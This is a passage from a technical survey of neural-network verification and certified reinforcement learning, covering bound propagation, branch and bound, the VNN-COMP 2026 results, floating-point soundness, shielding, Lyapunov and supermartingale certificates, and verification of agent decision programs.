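Each term is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The clauses can therefore all be true exactly when some input gives $y_1\ge 1$ and $y_2\le 0$. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many instances are much easier. Edoardo Manino of Manchester has built test problems on this principle, with up to 100 variables, because their correct answers are known in advance. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 problems.

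### Constraint solving, bound propagation, and branch and bound

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the main methods. Let $x$ lie in $[-1,1]$ and let

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. This holds because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove it from what each neuron computes.

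In constraint solving, the program writes the network as a set of formulas, adds the negation of the requirement, and uses a general-purpose solver to check whether all of them can hold at once. Here the first neuron becomes "either $x\ge0$ and $a=x$, or $x<0$ and $a=0$", the second becomes a similar pair of cases for $b$, and the added formula is $a+b>1.5$. When $x$ is positive, $a+b$ equals $x$, which is at most 1 and so cannot exceed 1.5. The negative case fails in the same way. The solver therefore finds no solution, which proves the requirement. The method is sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with each neuron.

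Bound propagation avoids cases altogether. In its simplest form it passes an interval through each layer. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, and $W$ is the layer's matrix of weights and $b$ its constants, the sums lie between

$$W^+l+W^-u+b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the interval for the next layer. This takes about as much work as running the network twice. In the example, both neurons lie in $[0,1]$, so $y$ lies in $[0,2]$. That is true but too loose to prove $y\le1.5$. Interval bounds lost the fact that the two neurons cannot both be 1, since one needs $x=1$ and the other $x=-1$.

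Linear bounds preserve some of that information. For a neuron whose sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the ReLU curve lies under the straight line joining its endpoints:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l).$$

In the example this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\tfrac12(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\tfrac12(1-x)$. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $y\le1$, which proves the requirement. CROWN carries such lines back through all the layers to the input. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower bound, and a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to tighten the result. The bounds are still somewhat loose at each neuron, and this looseness builds up in deep networks. The verifier then has to return "unknown", as the memory-saving lift tool did.

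Branch and bound splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Splitting the example at $x=0$ lets even the interval method prove $y\le1.5$. The second neuron is always off on $[0,1]$ and the first is always off on $[-1,0]$, so $y$ lies in $[0,1]$ on both halves. In a larger network, the program divides the range of an input or considers separately the cases where a chosen neuron is on and off. It discards each part whose bounds prove the requirement and divides the others again. The method is complete, meaning that with enough time it settles every question about a ReLU network. Better bounds reduce the number of splits because they settle parts earlier.

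In 2018 Rudy Bunel, Philip Torr, Pawan Kumar and colleagues at Oxford showed that the constraint solvers of the time could all be understood as forms of branch and bound. The solvers differed in how they chose the next part of the problem to examine, how they split it and how they computed its bounds. By combining the best choices from different tools, Bunel and colleagues built a verifier about a hundred times faster than earlier ones. The leading tools still use branch and bound, and now compute bounds for thousands of parts at once on graphics processors.

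### Verifiers from Oxford, Liverpool and Imperial

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., 2016) describes DLV, one of the earliest British verifiers, which Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu wrote at Oxford. DLV searches for misclassifications layer by layer. The user supplies an image, a region around it and a set of permitted changes, which the paper calls manipulations. DLV applies these in every combination, step by step, until it leaves the region or the label changes. It can start with the pixels or with the values inside a hidden layer, and it uses the constraint solver Z3 to choose regions and steps for deeper layers that cover those of earlier layers.

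The steps in DLV's search can jump over a misclassification. In a small demonstration, a network classified points as above or below a curve. DLV first tried the eight points one unit away from the point under test and found none with a different label, although the region contained some. It found one after moving to the first hidden layer and varying two neurons there. Huang and colleagues prove that the search is exhaustive if every step is minimal, meaning that no finer step would reveal a label different from those at both ends, but they acknowledge that computing minimal steps is impractical. Digital images have a natural smallest step, one brightness level, but trying every combination of those steps is usually impossible. In practice, therefore, the misclassifications DLV finds are stronger evidence than its reports of safety.

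The tool found many misclassifications, running on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. One network, which classified handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, had 600,810 parameters (the numbers set by training). For most of the images, changing fewer than 100 of the 21,632 values in the first layer was enough to change the label. When the tool could change only 40 values, it worked through the whole network for some images without finding a misclassification. In a test on German traffic signs, the tool took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. It took seconds to do the same with a speed limit of 80, which the network then classified as a limit of 30 with 99 per cent confidence.

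The largest network DLV was tested on was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. By changing 6,346 of the 3.2 million values in the network's second layer, DLV changed an image's label from street sign to bird house. It did not change the label of another street sign image when allowed to change 20,000 values. The Stanford constraint solver of the same period gave complete answers but was demonstrated on networks of 300 neurons.

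Huang then moved to Liverpool and continued to work with the Oxford group. In 2018 Wenjie Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published a way to compute the range of a network's outputs without looking at its neurons. It relies on a Lipschitz constant $K$, a number such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input. For the two-neuron example, adding the sizes of the weights gives $K=2$. Running the network at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ gives outputs of 1, 0 and 1. Between $-1$ and $0$, the output can climb at a slope of at most 2 from either end, and lines with that slope meet at a height of 1.5. The same holds between $0$ and $1$, so three runs prove that $y\le1.5$. The amount of computation depends much more on the number of inputs that may vary than on the number of neurons, so the method suits a large network with a few varying inputs but not a change to every pixel.

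The same researchers, with Min Wu and Matthew Wicker, treated the search for adversarial examples as a game. One player chooses a feature of the image and the other decides how to change its pixels. If the players cooperate, the best outcome is the smallest change that alters the label. If they compete, the outcome measures how robust a feature is. As with DLV, the analysis covers a grid of possible images, but a Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change between grid points.

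The Liverpool work also included testing. Youcheng Sun, Huang, Daniel Kroening and colleagues adapted a criterion from aviation software, under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. For a network, the conditions are neurons switching on and off. Their tools generate images that trigger on-off combinations that earlier tests missed. Testing can handle larger networks than proof can, but meeting the criterion doesn't show that a network is robust.

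At Imperial, Alessio Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti reported in 2017 on a method that passes the problem to the optimisation software that companies use for scheduling and logistics. For a neuron with sum $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $a$, they add a switch $d$, which is 0 or 1, and constraints of the form

$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le u\,d,\qquad a\le z-l(1-d).$$

The constraints force $a=z$ when $d=1$, and $a=0$ and $z\le0$ when $d=0$. The optimiser can search for an input that produces a forbidden output, and if it proves that none exists, the requirement holds. The number of switches like $d$ grows with the network, so the worst-case solving time is still exponential.

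VeriNet, which Patrick Henriksen and Lomuscio introduced in 2020, combined bound propagation with splitting and a search for counterexamples. It expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of the network's inputs, which preserves information about which neurons depend on the same input. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this works particularly well for networks with few inputs. Their example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for advising an aircraft which way to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 neurons but only five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. Some ACAS Xu requirements cover ranges of input values rather than the neighbourhood of one example.

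### From requirements in metres to questions about a network

Engineers write requirements about distances and speeds, but a network's inputs and outputs are usually rescaled numbers. Suppose a network sets a robot's speed as it approaches a doorway, and the engineer wants to be sure the robot can stop before hitting the frame. The network's input is the distance in metres divided by 10, and its output is the speed in metres per second divided by 2.

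The talk slides on the Topos Institute (2025) site show how to divide such a proof into three parts. The engineer first proves, from the robot's brakes and the layout of the doorway, that the robot can always stop if its speed is at most 0.5 metres per second whenever it is within a metre of the frame. The second proof translates this condition into the network's rescaled units, in which the output must be at most 0.25 for every input from 0 to 0.1. The third proof, which a neural network verifier can attempt, shows that the network meets that condition. An engineer who forgot the rescaling and asked for an output of at most 0.5 would get a valid proof that the robot approaches at no more than 1 metre per second, twice the intended limit.

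Vehicle, a specification language by Matthew Daggitt, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and others at Heriot-Watt and partner universities, is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The engineer writes the requirement once, in physical terms, and Vehicle's compiler turns it into a question for the verifier. A theorem prover such as Isabelle can then use the result in the proof about the robot. Daggitt (2026) reports that writing the network inside the theorem prover fails in practice. Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, and just writing one down may crash the prover. Another obstacle is that PyTorch, the software in which many researchers build networks, has more than 3,500 types of operation.

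The translation is much harder when the input is language. Komendantskaya and colleagues built a benchmark from medical queries and from users' questions to a chatbot about whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies a version of the list reduced to 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use a verifier to check whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

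In the 2026 competition, the two best tools settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that supplies its input.

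### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, which can be as short as 20 seconds. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and an incorrect result loses 150. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100.

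α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won in 2026, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. The table gives the figures for six of the thirteen tools.

| Tool | Developed at | Place | Instances solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Illinois and others | 1 | 3,164 | 94% |
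| vibecheck | Stony Brook | 2 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | CEA List, France | 3 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason | 4 | 2,637 | 78% |
| Bright | Kent | 7 | 2,048 | 61% |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 9 | 1,551 | 46% |

The winner's share is 91 per cent without the chatbot and medical questions, which make up almost a third of the instances. Researchers propose the instances and participants vote on which ones count, so they are not a random sample of what a company might want to verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved nearly half of the instances. Another 60 were hard questions about image classifiers trained for robustness, some of which α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. It solved 38 of the 60.

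Bright's seventh place was an improvement for Britain, since none of the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) came from a British institution. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva, who had earlier worked with Lomuscio at Imperial, are still developing Bright. It handles only some kinds of ReLU network, so it entered 11 of the 24 main benchmarks. On those, it solved 2,048 of 2,408 instances (85 per cent, against 96 per cent for the winner), and none of its results was marked incorrect.

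Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck, which came second, over two months with Anthropic's AI coding assistant, Claude Code, which wrote most of it. The tool finished 65 points behind the winner, out of a possible 2,400, and had no incorrect results in the main track, where α,β-CROWN had one.

That record does not establish that vibecheck is sound, nor would a similar record for a tool written by people. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most tools provide no comparable way to check a reported proof. The organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark of small image transformers, the Australian tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have better methods for these networks, but its results elsewhere included ten errors.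 The benchmark's designers had also removed the instances with known counterexamples, so a false proof was unlikely to be exposed.

Ladner and colleagues propose, as one long-term remedy, requiring tools to output a proof certificate that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust the checker, much as users of Milner's LCF trust its small kernel, and it would matter less who or what wrote the verifier.

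Most of the networks in the competition have between a few thousand and a few million parameters, although a few have tens of millions. The largest, with 138 million, is VGG16, the classifier on which Huang and colleagues tried DLV. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for it, which covered changes to anything from a single pixel to every pixel. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on how many neurons could be either on or off within the region. The transformers in the benchmark have only about 70,000 parameters, yet the winner left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the verification of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, as still at a very early stage.

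### Floating-point arithmetic

The formulas for bounds and constraints treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Working from left to right, a computer therefore evaluates $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ as 0 but $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ as 1. Graphics processors divide long sums between many parallel units, and the order of addition, and with it the result, can vary between machines or even between runs.

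Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns what the deployed computer calculates. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, so a verifier can handle its own rounding carefully and still prove a property that the deployed network lacks.

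An attacker can exploit the difference between exact arithmetic and a computer's rounded arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes $s=2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, and a later layer adds $1000(1-s)$ to the score of the wrong class. In exact arithmetic $s=1$, so nothing is added and a verifier may prove the network robust. On a computer that works from left to right in single precision, $s=0$ and the network always chooses the wrong class. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, triggered by the precision or the order of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

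An ordinary network has no such switch, and its label is unlikely to change if its margin is much larger than the likely rounding error, although this does not prove that the label will stay the same. Szász and colleagues also cite work showing that changing the order of operations alone can create an adversarial input. The risk is greatest for inputs whose margin is close to zero.

Earlier VNN-COMP rules accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, to allow for rounding, so one tool could prove a requirement while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers began to evaluate each counterexample with a fixed version of the software. The input had to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output came within $10^{-4}$ of a violation, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not penalise a tool that had reported a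 proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference calculation itself uses floating-point numbers.

A more direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents the first rigorous study of how well automatic software verifiers do this. These tools analyse floating-point operations in ordinary programs, but they scale poorly to large networks, and some engineers have gone back to models with exact arithmetic or abandoned proof for testing. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a known limit on rounding error. A verifier can include that error in its bounds, but engineers then have to deploy the network in the same arithmetic.

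## Learned controllers with proofs attached

A controller is the part of a machine that chooses its actions. Each action changes the situation in which the controller has to choose again, whereas an image classifier's label for one photograph does not affect the next photograph. Many controllers now come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually finds a policy, or strategy, that earns more. The agent usually learns without a model of its surroundings, so a verifier has to check a policy that nobody wrote, with no model to check it against. Verification researchers have responded by changing the reward, restricting the actions the agent can take while it learns, or checking the finished policy.

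### Turning a formula into a reward

Take a robot that must fetch a parcel from a storeroom, bring it to an office and never touch the stairs:

$$\mathbf{F}(\textit{store} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\textit{office}) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{stairs}.$$

A reward for being in the office would teach the robot to go straight there without the parcel. The right reward depends on where the robot has been, but standard reinforcement learning assumes that it depends only on the present state and action. An automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, records this history. Here it needs four states: no parcel yet, parcel collected, parcel delivered, and failed. The robot learns using both its position and the automaton's state, so it treats being in the corridor with the parcel differently from being there without it. It receives the reward when the automaton reaches "parcel delivered".

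At Oxford, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, automated this for any formula of linear temporal logic. Their program builds the automaton from the formula and tracks its state as the agent moves. For a task that never ends, such as patrolling two rooms, the program rewards the agent the first time it visits each room in a round, and starts a new round once the agent has visited both.

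For systems with finitely many states, they use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes the correction

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far each experience shifts the estimate, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that the resulting policy completes the task with the highest possible probability. If no policy can complete it, theirs meets as many of the conditions as possible.

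The result holds only with a suitable discount. If the robot at the doorway earns a reward of 1 for getting through and the discount is 0.99 per second, always going fast is worth 0.957 and always going slowly is worth 0.934. The robot therefore learns to go fast, although this more than triples the risk of a collision. One remedy Hasanbeig and colleagues describe is to discount only when the agent collects a reward. The two values then equal the probabilities of getting through, 0.978 and 0.994, and the robot learns to go slowly.

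On a simulated floor of 1,600 squares, the program also estimated the probability of success while it learned, and its estimates matched the results from PRISM, which had been given the transition probabilities. In a version of Pac-Man with more than 80,000 states, it found a reliable winning policy after almost 80,000 games, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning never did. In the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with over 700,000 states, it learned to fetch the key and open the door after about a day's training on an ordinary computer. A well-known deep-learning agent had averaged a score of zero on that game, but that agent worked from the raw screen, whereas Hasanbeig and colleagues located the objects for their program and cut the available actions from 18 to 6.

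The proof guarantees convergence only in a limit that training never reaches, so it does not establish how good the policy is when training stops. It also does not apply when positions vary continuously. For a simulated Mars rover, the Oxford program used a separate neural network for each automaton state, and the evidence that it worked was experimental.

A designer can also write the machine directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes automata with rewards on their transitions, which the agent can inspect. An agent that knows the machine can learn more from each experience. For example, one trip along the corridor can update its estimates both for when it is carrying the parcel and for when it does not yet have it.

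Ordinary reward machines cannot express a deadline. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, including David Parker and Marta Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds clocks to the machine and lets the agent choose to wait. In one example, a taxi must pick up a passenger by time 14 and earns more for driving slowly. Time could make the table of estimates infinite, but a clock's exact value no longer matters once it has passed the largest number in the machine. Roy and colleagues prove that their versions of Q-learning converge to policies that are optimal or as close to optimal as the user likes. As before, the proof covers finite systems and holds in the limit.

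### Shielding

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it learns, which is unacceptable if it could fall down real stairs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues in Texas, Graz and Bremen, places a verified component called a shield between the agent and its environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

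The shield has to look ahead. For example, a robot might start each second by raising or lowering its speed by one metre per second, or keeping it, and then travel at that speed until the next second. At three metres per second it needs three metres to stop, because it covers two metres in the next second and one in the one after. If the stairs are only two metres away, the robot is still on the floor but is certain to fall.

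To find such states, an algorithm first marks every state in which the robot has fallen. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Every unmarked state has at least one action that leads only to other unmarked states, and the shield permits exactly those actions. When the robot is moving at two metres per second with five metres left, the shield blocks acceleration because it would lead to a marked state, two metres from the stairs at three metres per second. The shield still allows the robot to hold its speed or brake, and the agent can learn which of the permitted actions works best.

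The shield guarantees that no run of the model breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, however badly the agent learns. Its designer does not need to understand the agent and can leave out of the model any details that don't affect the rule. But the model must be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real environment might do. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking and the model doesn't allow for this, the shield will let the robot go too fast. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that another drawback is that the policy always needs its shield. An agent that has never had to learn about the stairs may walk off them if someone removes the shield.

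Oxford researchers have extended shielding to agents that cannot observe their full state. Parker's *Publications* lists two such papers from 2024, both with Shili Sheng and Lu Feng. One adds a shield to planning under partial observability. The other, for robots among moving agents, combines the shield with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin around each forecast. The margin makes the shield more realistic, but the actual outcome can still fall outside it.

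### Lyapunov functions and the certificate loop

A proof certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Consider a system with a single number $x$ that halves at every step, so that $x$ becomes $0.5x$. The function $V(x)=x^2$ is zero at $x=0$ and positive everywhere else, and

$$V(0.5x) = 0.25x^2 = \tfrac14 V(x).$$

From $x=100$, $V$ falls from 10,000 to 2,500 to 625 and on towards zero, which forces $x$ towards zero too. A function that is positive away from the target and falls at every step is called a Lyapunov function. It works like the falling quantity in Turing's proof that a program stops, because proving that any single step lowers it covers runs of any length.

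Nobody knows a general method of finding Lyapunov functions for complicated systems. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to be the function. This network is separate from the controller and only assigns a number to each state.

The search is a loop between a learner and a checker. The learner starts with a few sample states and adjusts its candidate until $V$ is positive and falling at all of them. The checker then searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where either condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and retrains. If the checker proves that none exists, the loop stops. For the halving system, with candidates of the form $ax^2+bx$, the loop might run as follows.

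| Round | Sample states | Candidate $V(x)$ | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | $x$ | Fails at $-1$, where $V=-1$ |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, −1 | $x^2+0.5x$ | Fails at $-0.25$, where $V=-0.0625$ |
| 3 | 1, 0.5, −1, −0.25 | $x^2$ | No counterexample |

In the third round, the checker looks for a nonzero $x$ with $x^2\le0$ or $0.25x^2\ge x^2$. Simple algebra rules out both for every nonzero real number, not just the four samples.

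The learner does not need to be reliable, because the checker will reject any bad candidate that results from poor training data or a bug in the learner's code. Such mistakes waste time but cannot lead to a proof of a false claim. Users need to trust only the checker and the model of the system. The 2020 work used the constraint solver Z3, which handles polynomials by exact symbolic reasoning, so rounding errors in training do not make its proofs unsound. The government research agency ARIA later built a programme around the same split between learning and checking.

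The loop is not guaranteed to finish. In round 3 the learner could have proposed $x^2+0.1x$, which passes at all four samples but fails at $-0.05$, and it could then keep proposing functions that fail by smaller amounts, closer to zero. Abate and colleagues add 20 random points near each counterexample to discourage such sequences, and in their tests they gave up after 100 rounds.

Their systems had two or three variables that change continuously, so the condition is that $V$ always has a negative rate of change. One was

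$$\dot x = -x+xy,\qquad \dot y=-y,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. Within a circle of radius 100, a network with two hidden neurons yielded a valid certificate in the third round. Across four systems, the loop covered regions with radii from 100 to 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds. A similar earlier method managed a radius of 1 and had to leave out a small area around the equilibrium, so it proved only that the system ends up nearby. The certificates of Abate and colleagues establish asymptotic stability, which means that the system stays close to the equilibrium if it starts close enough, and eventually settles there.

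Checking often took most of the time, including 33.1 of the 33.3 seconds in the slowest of the four cases. Larger networks took longer, and for the system above, every network with two hidden layers timed out at a radius of 200.

### Supermartingales

Real systems are noisy. Let $x$ become $0.5x+w$, where $w$ is a fresh random number between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Now $V=x^2$ may rise by chance, but its expected next value is

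$$\mathbb{E}[V(0.5x+w)] = 0.25x^2 + \tfrac{1}{300}.$$

Whenever $x$ is outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1, the expected next value of $V = x^2$ is at least $1/240$ below its present value. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. Since $V$ cannot go below zero, it cannot keep losing $1/240$ on average forever, so $x$ enters the range with probability one. From $x=1$, the certificate guarantees that the expected number of steps is at most 240. The true figure is about four, so a valid certificate can give a loose bound.

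"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "certainly". If the noise were 0.1 every time, $x$ would approach 0.2 and never enter the range. That sequence is possible in the model but has probability zero.

Alessandro Abate at Oxford has developed these certificates with Mirco Giacobbe, who moved from Oxford to Birmingham, and Diptarko Roy. Their *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) covers every property that linear temporal logic can express, including "the robot returns to its charger again and again". *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) proves lower bounds on the probability that a property holds, which is useful when it holds in most runs but not all. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) provides certificates that are complete for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, meaning that every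 true property of such a system has a certificate, though it may be hard to find.

Finding certificates is the main difficulty, because the usual optimisation methods scale poorly. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that reinforcement learning may already compute what is needed. A policy's value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step once it reaches its target and stays there, with a discount of 0.9. The value is 10 at the target and 9, 8.1 and 7.29 at states one, two and three steps away. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, which fall as the agent approaches the target. The same subtraction gives a valid certificate for any temporal-logic task that the policy completes with probability one, provided the reward is suitable and there is a limit on how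 long the policy is expected to take.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with eight tasks. For each task they took one policy that succeeds with probability one and one that does not. All eight successful policies yielded valid certificates and the other eight failed the check, in agreement with PRISM. They computed the value functions by solving the equations exactly, which is feasible for 400 squares. In a continuous system, a neural network would only approximate these functions, and they leave that case to future work. They know of no method that learns such certificates from data for the full range of temporal-logic properties.

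### Guarantees based on samples

Shields and certificates need a model of the system. The convergence proofs for Q-learning don't, but they only describe what happens if training continues indefinitely. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a finished policy without a model. The Oxford team, which includes Abate and Parker, considers a policy meant for many tasks, such as walking with bodies of different weights, and calculates how likely it is to perform well enough on an unseen task.

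The user picks a threshold, say a success rate of 90 per cent, draws 250 tasks at random and runs the policy 1,000 times on each. If the policy fell below the threshold on 2 per cent of all possible tasks, the chance that 250 random draws would include none of those tasks would be only $0.98^{250}$, or 0.6 per cent. So if the policy meets the threshold on all 250, the user can claim with 99 per cent confidence that it does so on at least 98 per cent of all possible tasks.

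However, a thousand runs give only an estimate of the success rate on each task. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each estimate with a cautious lower bound, and allow for the chance that some of these bounds are wrong. At the settings in their main experiments, their formula reduces the 98 per cent to about 94 per cent.

The number of samples needed does not depend on the system's complexity. The team certified policies for simulated walking and running bodies, and a policy trained with Mathias Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* (2024), which learns a single policy for many temporal-logic tasks. The certified figures stayed below the success levels measured in ten million further runs per environment, as they should, and were often close to them. The guarantee holds only if the new task comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so tests in a simulator do not certify a robot in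 a warehouse. Schnitzer and colleagues list transfer from simulation to real robots as future work.

An absolute guarantee covers every run of a model, while a probabilistic one gives a proved probability that a run meets the specification. A guarantee based on samples can be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative.

| Work | Largest systems reported | Guarantee | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues on Lyapunov networks | Three continuous variables | The system settles at its equilibrium | Certain |
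| Abate and colleagues on value functions | 400 squares | The policy completes the task with probability one | Probabilistic |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | Over 700,000 states | The policy has the best possible chance of success, in the limit of training | Probabilistic |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Simulated walking bodies | A stated share of new tasks meets the threshold, with 99% confidence | Sample-based |

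### What the designer has to supply

These methods all start from a task already expressed as a formula or a reward. A Lyapunov function can prove that a system settles at zero, but not that zero is the desired state. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character loses a life if it falls too far, but the formula did not cover falls, so the reward did not penalise them.

The symbols in a formula also need definitions. Hasanbeig and colleagues could use "key", "door" and "skull" because software can locate those objects on the screen. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a letter to a landlord is tactful. Even a reward that a designer can write down may misstate what people want, a problem that other Oxford researchers study. In 2025 Rajarshi Roy, Yash Pote, Parker and Kwiatkowska published a method that learns probabilistic temporal-logic formulas from examples of behaviour. People then don't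 have to write the formula by hand, but a formula can fit all the examples and still fail to express what people wanted.

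## Verification of robots' and vehicles' decisions

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues, first at Liverpool and later at Manchester, have mostly worked on machines whose main decisions come from a short program written by a person, rather than from a learned policy, which is hard to read. Other software handles the sensing and steering. The group proves properties of the decision-making program alone, which makes the proofs feasible but limits what they establish about the whole machine.

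### Beliefs, goals and plans

Control software keeps a car in its lane on a motorway through small, continuous corrections, which control engineers already know how to analyse. A separate program, called an agent, makes larger choices, such as when to change lane. An abstraction engine between the two turns measurements into simple statements, so a distance of 17.3 metres might become "the gap is safe".

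In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues explain why they separate a system's decisions from its equations of motion. The usual alternative, a hybrid automaton, combines both in a single model. Such models become very hard to check as the decisions get more complicated, and the result usually applies to the model rather than the program that will run.

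The agent stores lists of entries that are metaphorically called beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The lists record the reasons for each choice, so after an accident an investigator can look up what information the agent had and which goals it was pursuing.

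In Gwendolen, the group's programming language, a plan for leaving a convoy might look like this:

```
+!leave : {B permission, B gap_safe} <- perf(change_lane)
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, which here is a new goal to leave. The braces contain the beliefs the agent must hold, and the action follows the arrow.

The group's model checker, AJPF, extends a NASA tool for checking Java programs. It checks the agent program that will control the vehicle by running it and exploring every possibility wherever more than one thing could happen next. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the checking happens before deployment, so it does not slow the robot down.

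AJPF's specifications add beliefs, goals, intentions and actions to temporal logic. With B for "the agent believes", a safety requirement changes from

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{bad} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\mathrm{B}\,\neg\textit{bad}.$$

The original formula means that nothing bad ever happens, while the new one means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. A proof of this kind shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but not that the action is safe.

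Dennis and colleagues give two reasons for settling for the weaker claim. First, a proof about real events needs a model of the real world, and users may not be able to find all its assumptions. Second, the agent often replaces a pilot or driver, in which case the main concern is whether it makes the decisions a person would make with the same information.

### A car leaving a platoon

In a platoon, vehicles drive themselves a few metres apart behind a lead vehicle with a human driver. Suppose that leaving means returning control to the car's own driver and changing lane. The car may leave only if it believes it has the leader's permission and believes the gap in front is safe:

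$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\textit{leave} \rightarrow (\mathrm{B}\,\textit{permission} \wedge \mathrm{B}\,\textit{gap})\big).$$

The checker does not simulate a road. It gives the agent every combination of the two beliefs and examines what the program does.

| Believes it has permission | Believes the gap is safe | Program's choice | Is the rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Leave | Yes |
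| Yes | No | Stay | Yes |
| No | Yes | Stay | Yes |
| No | No | Stay | Yes |

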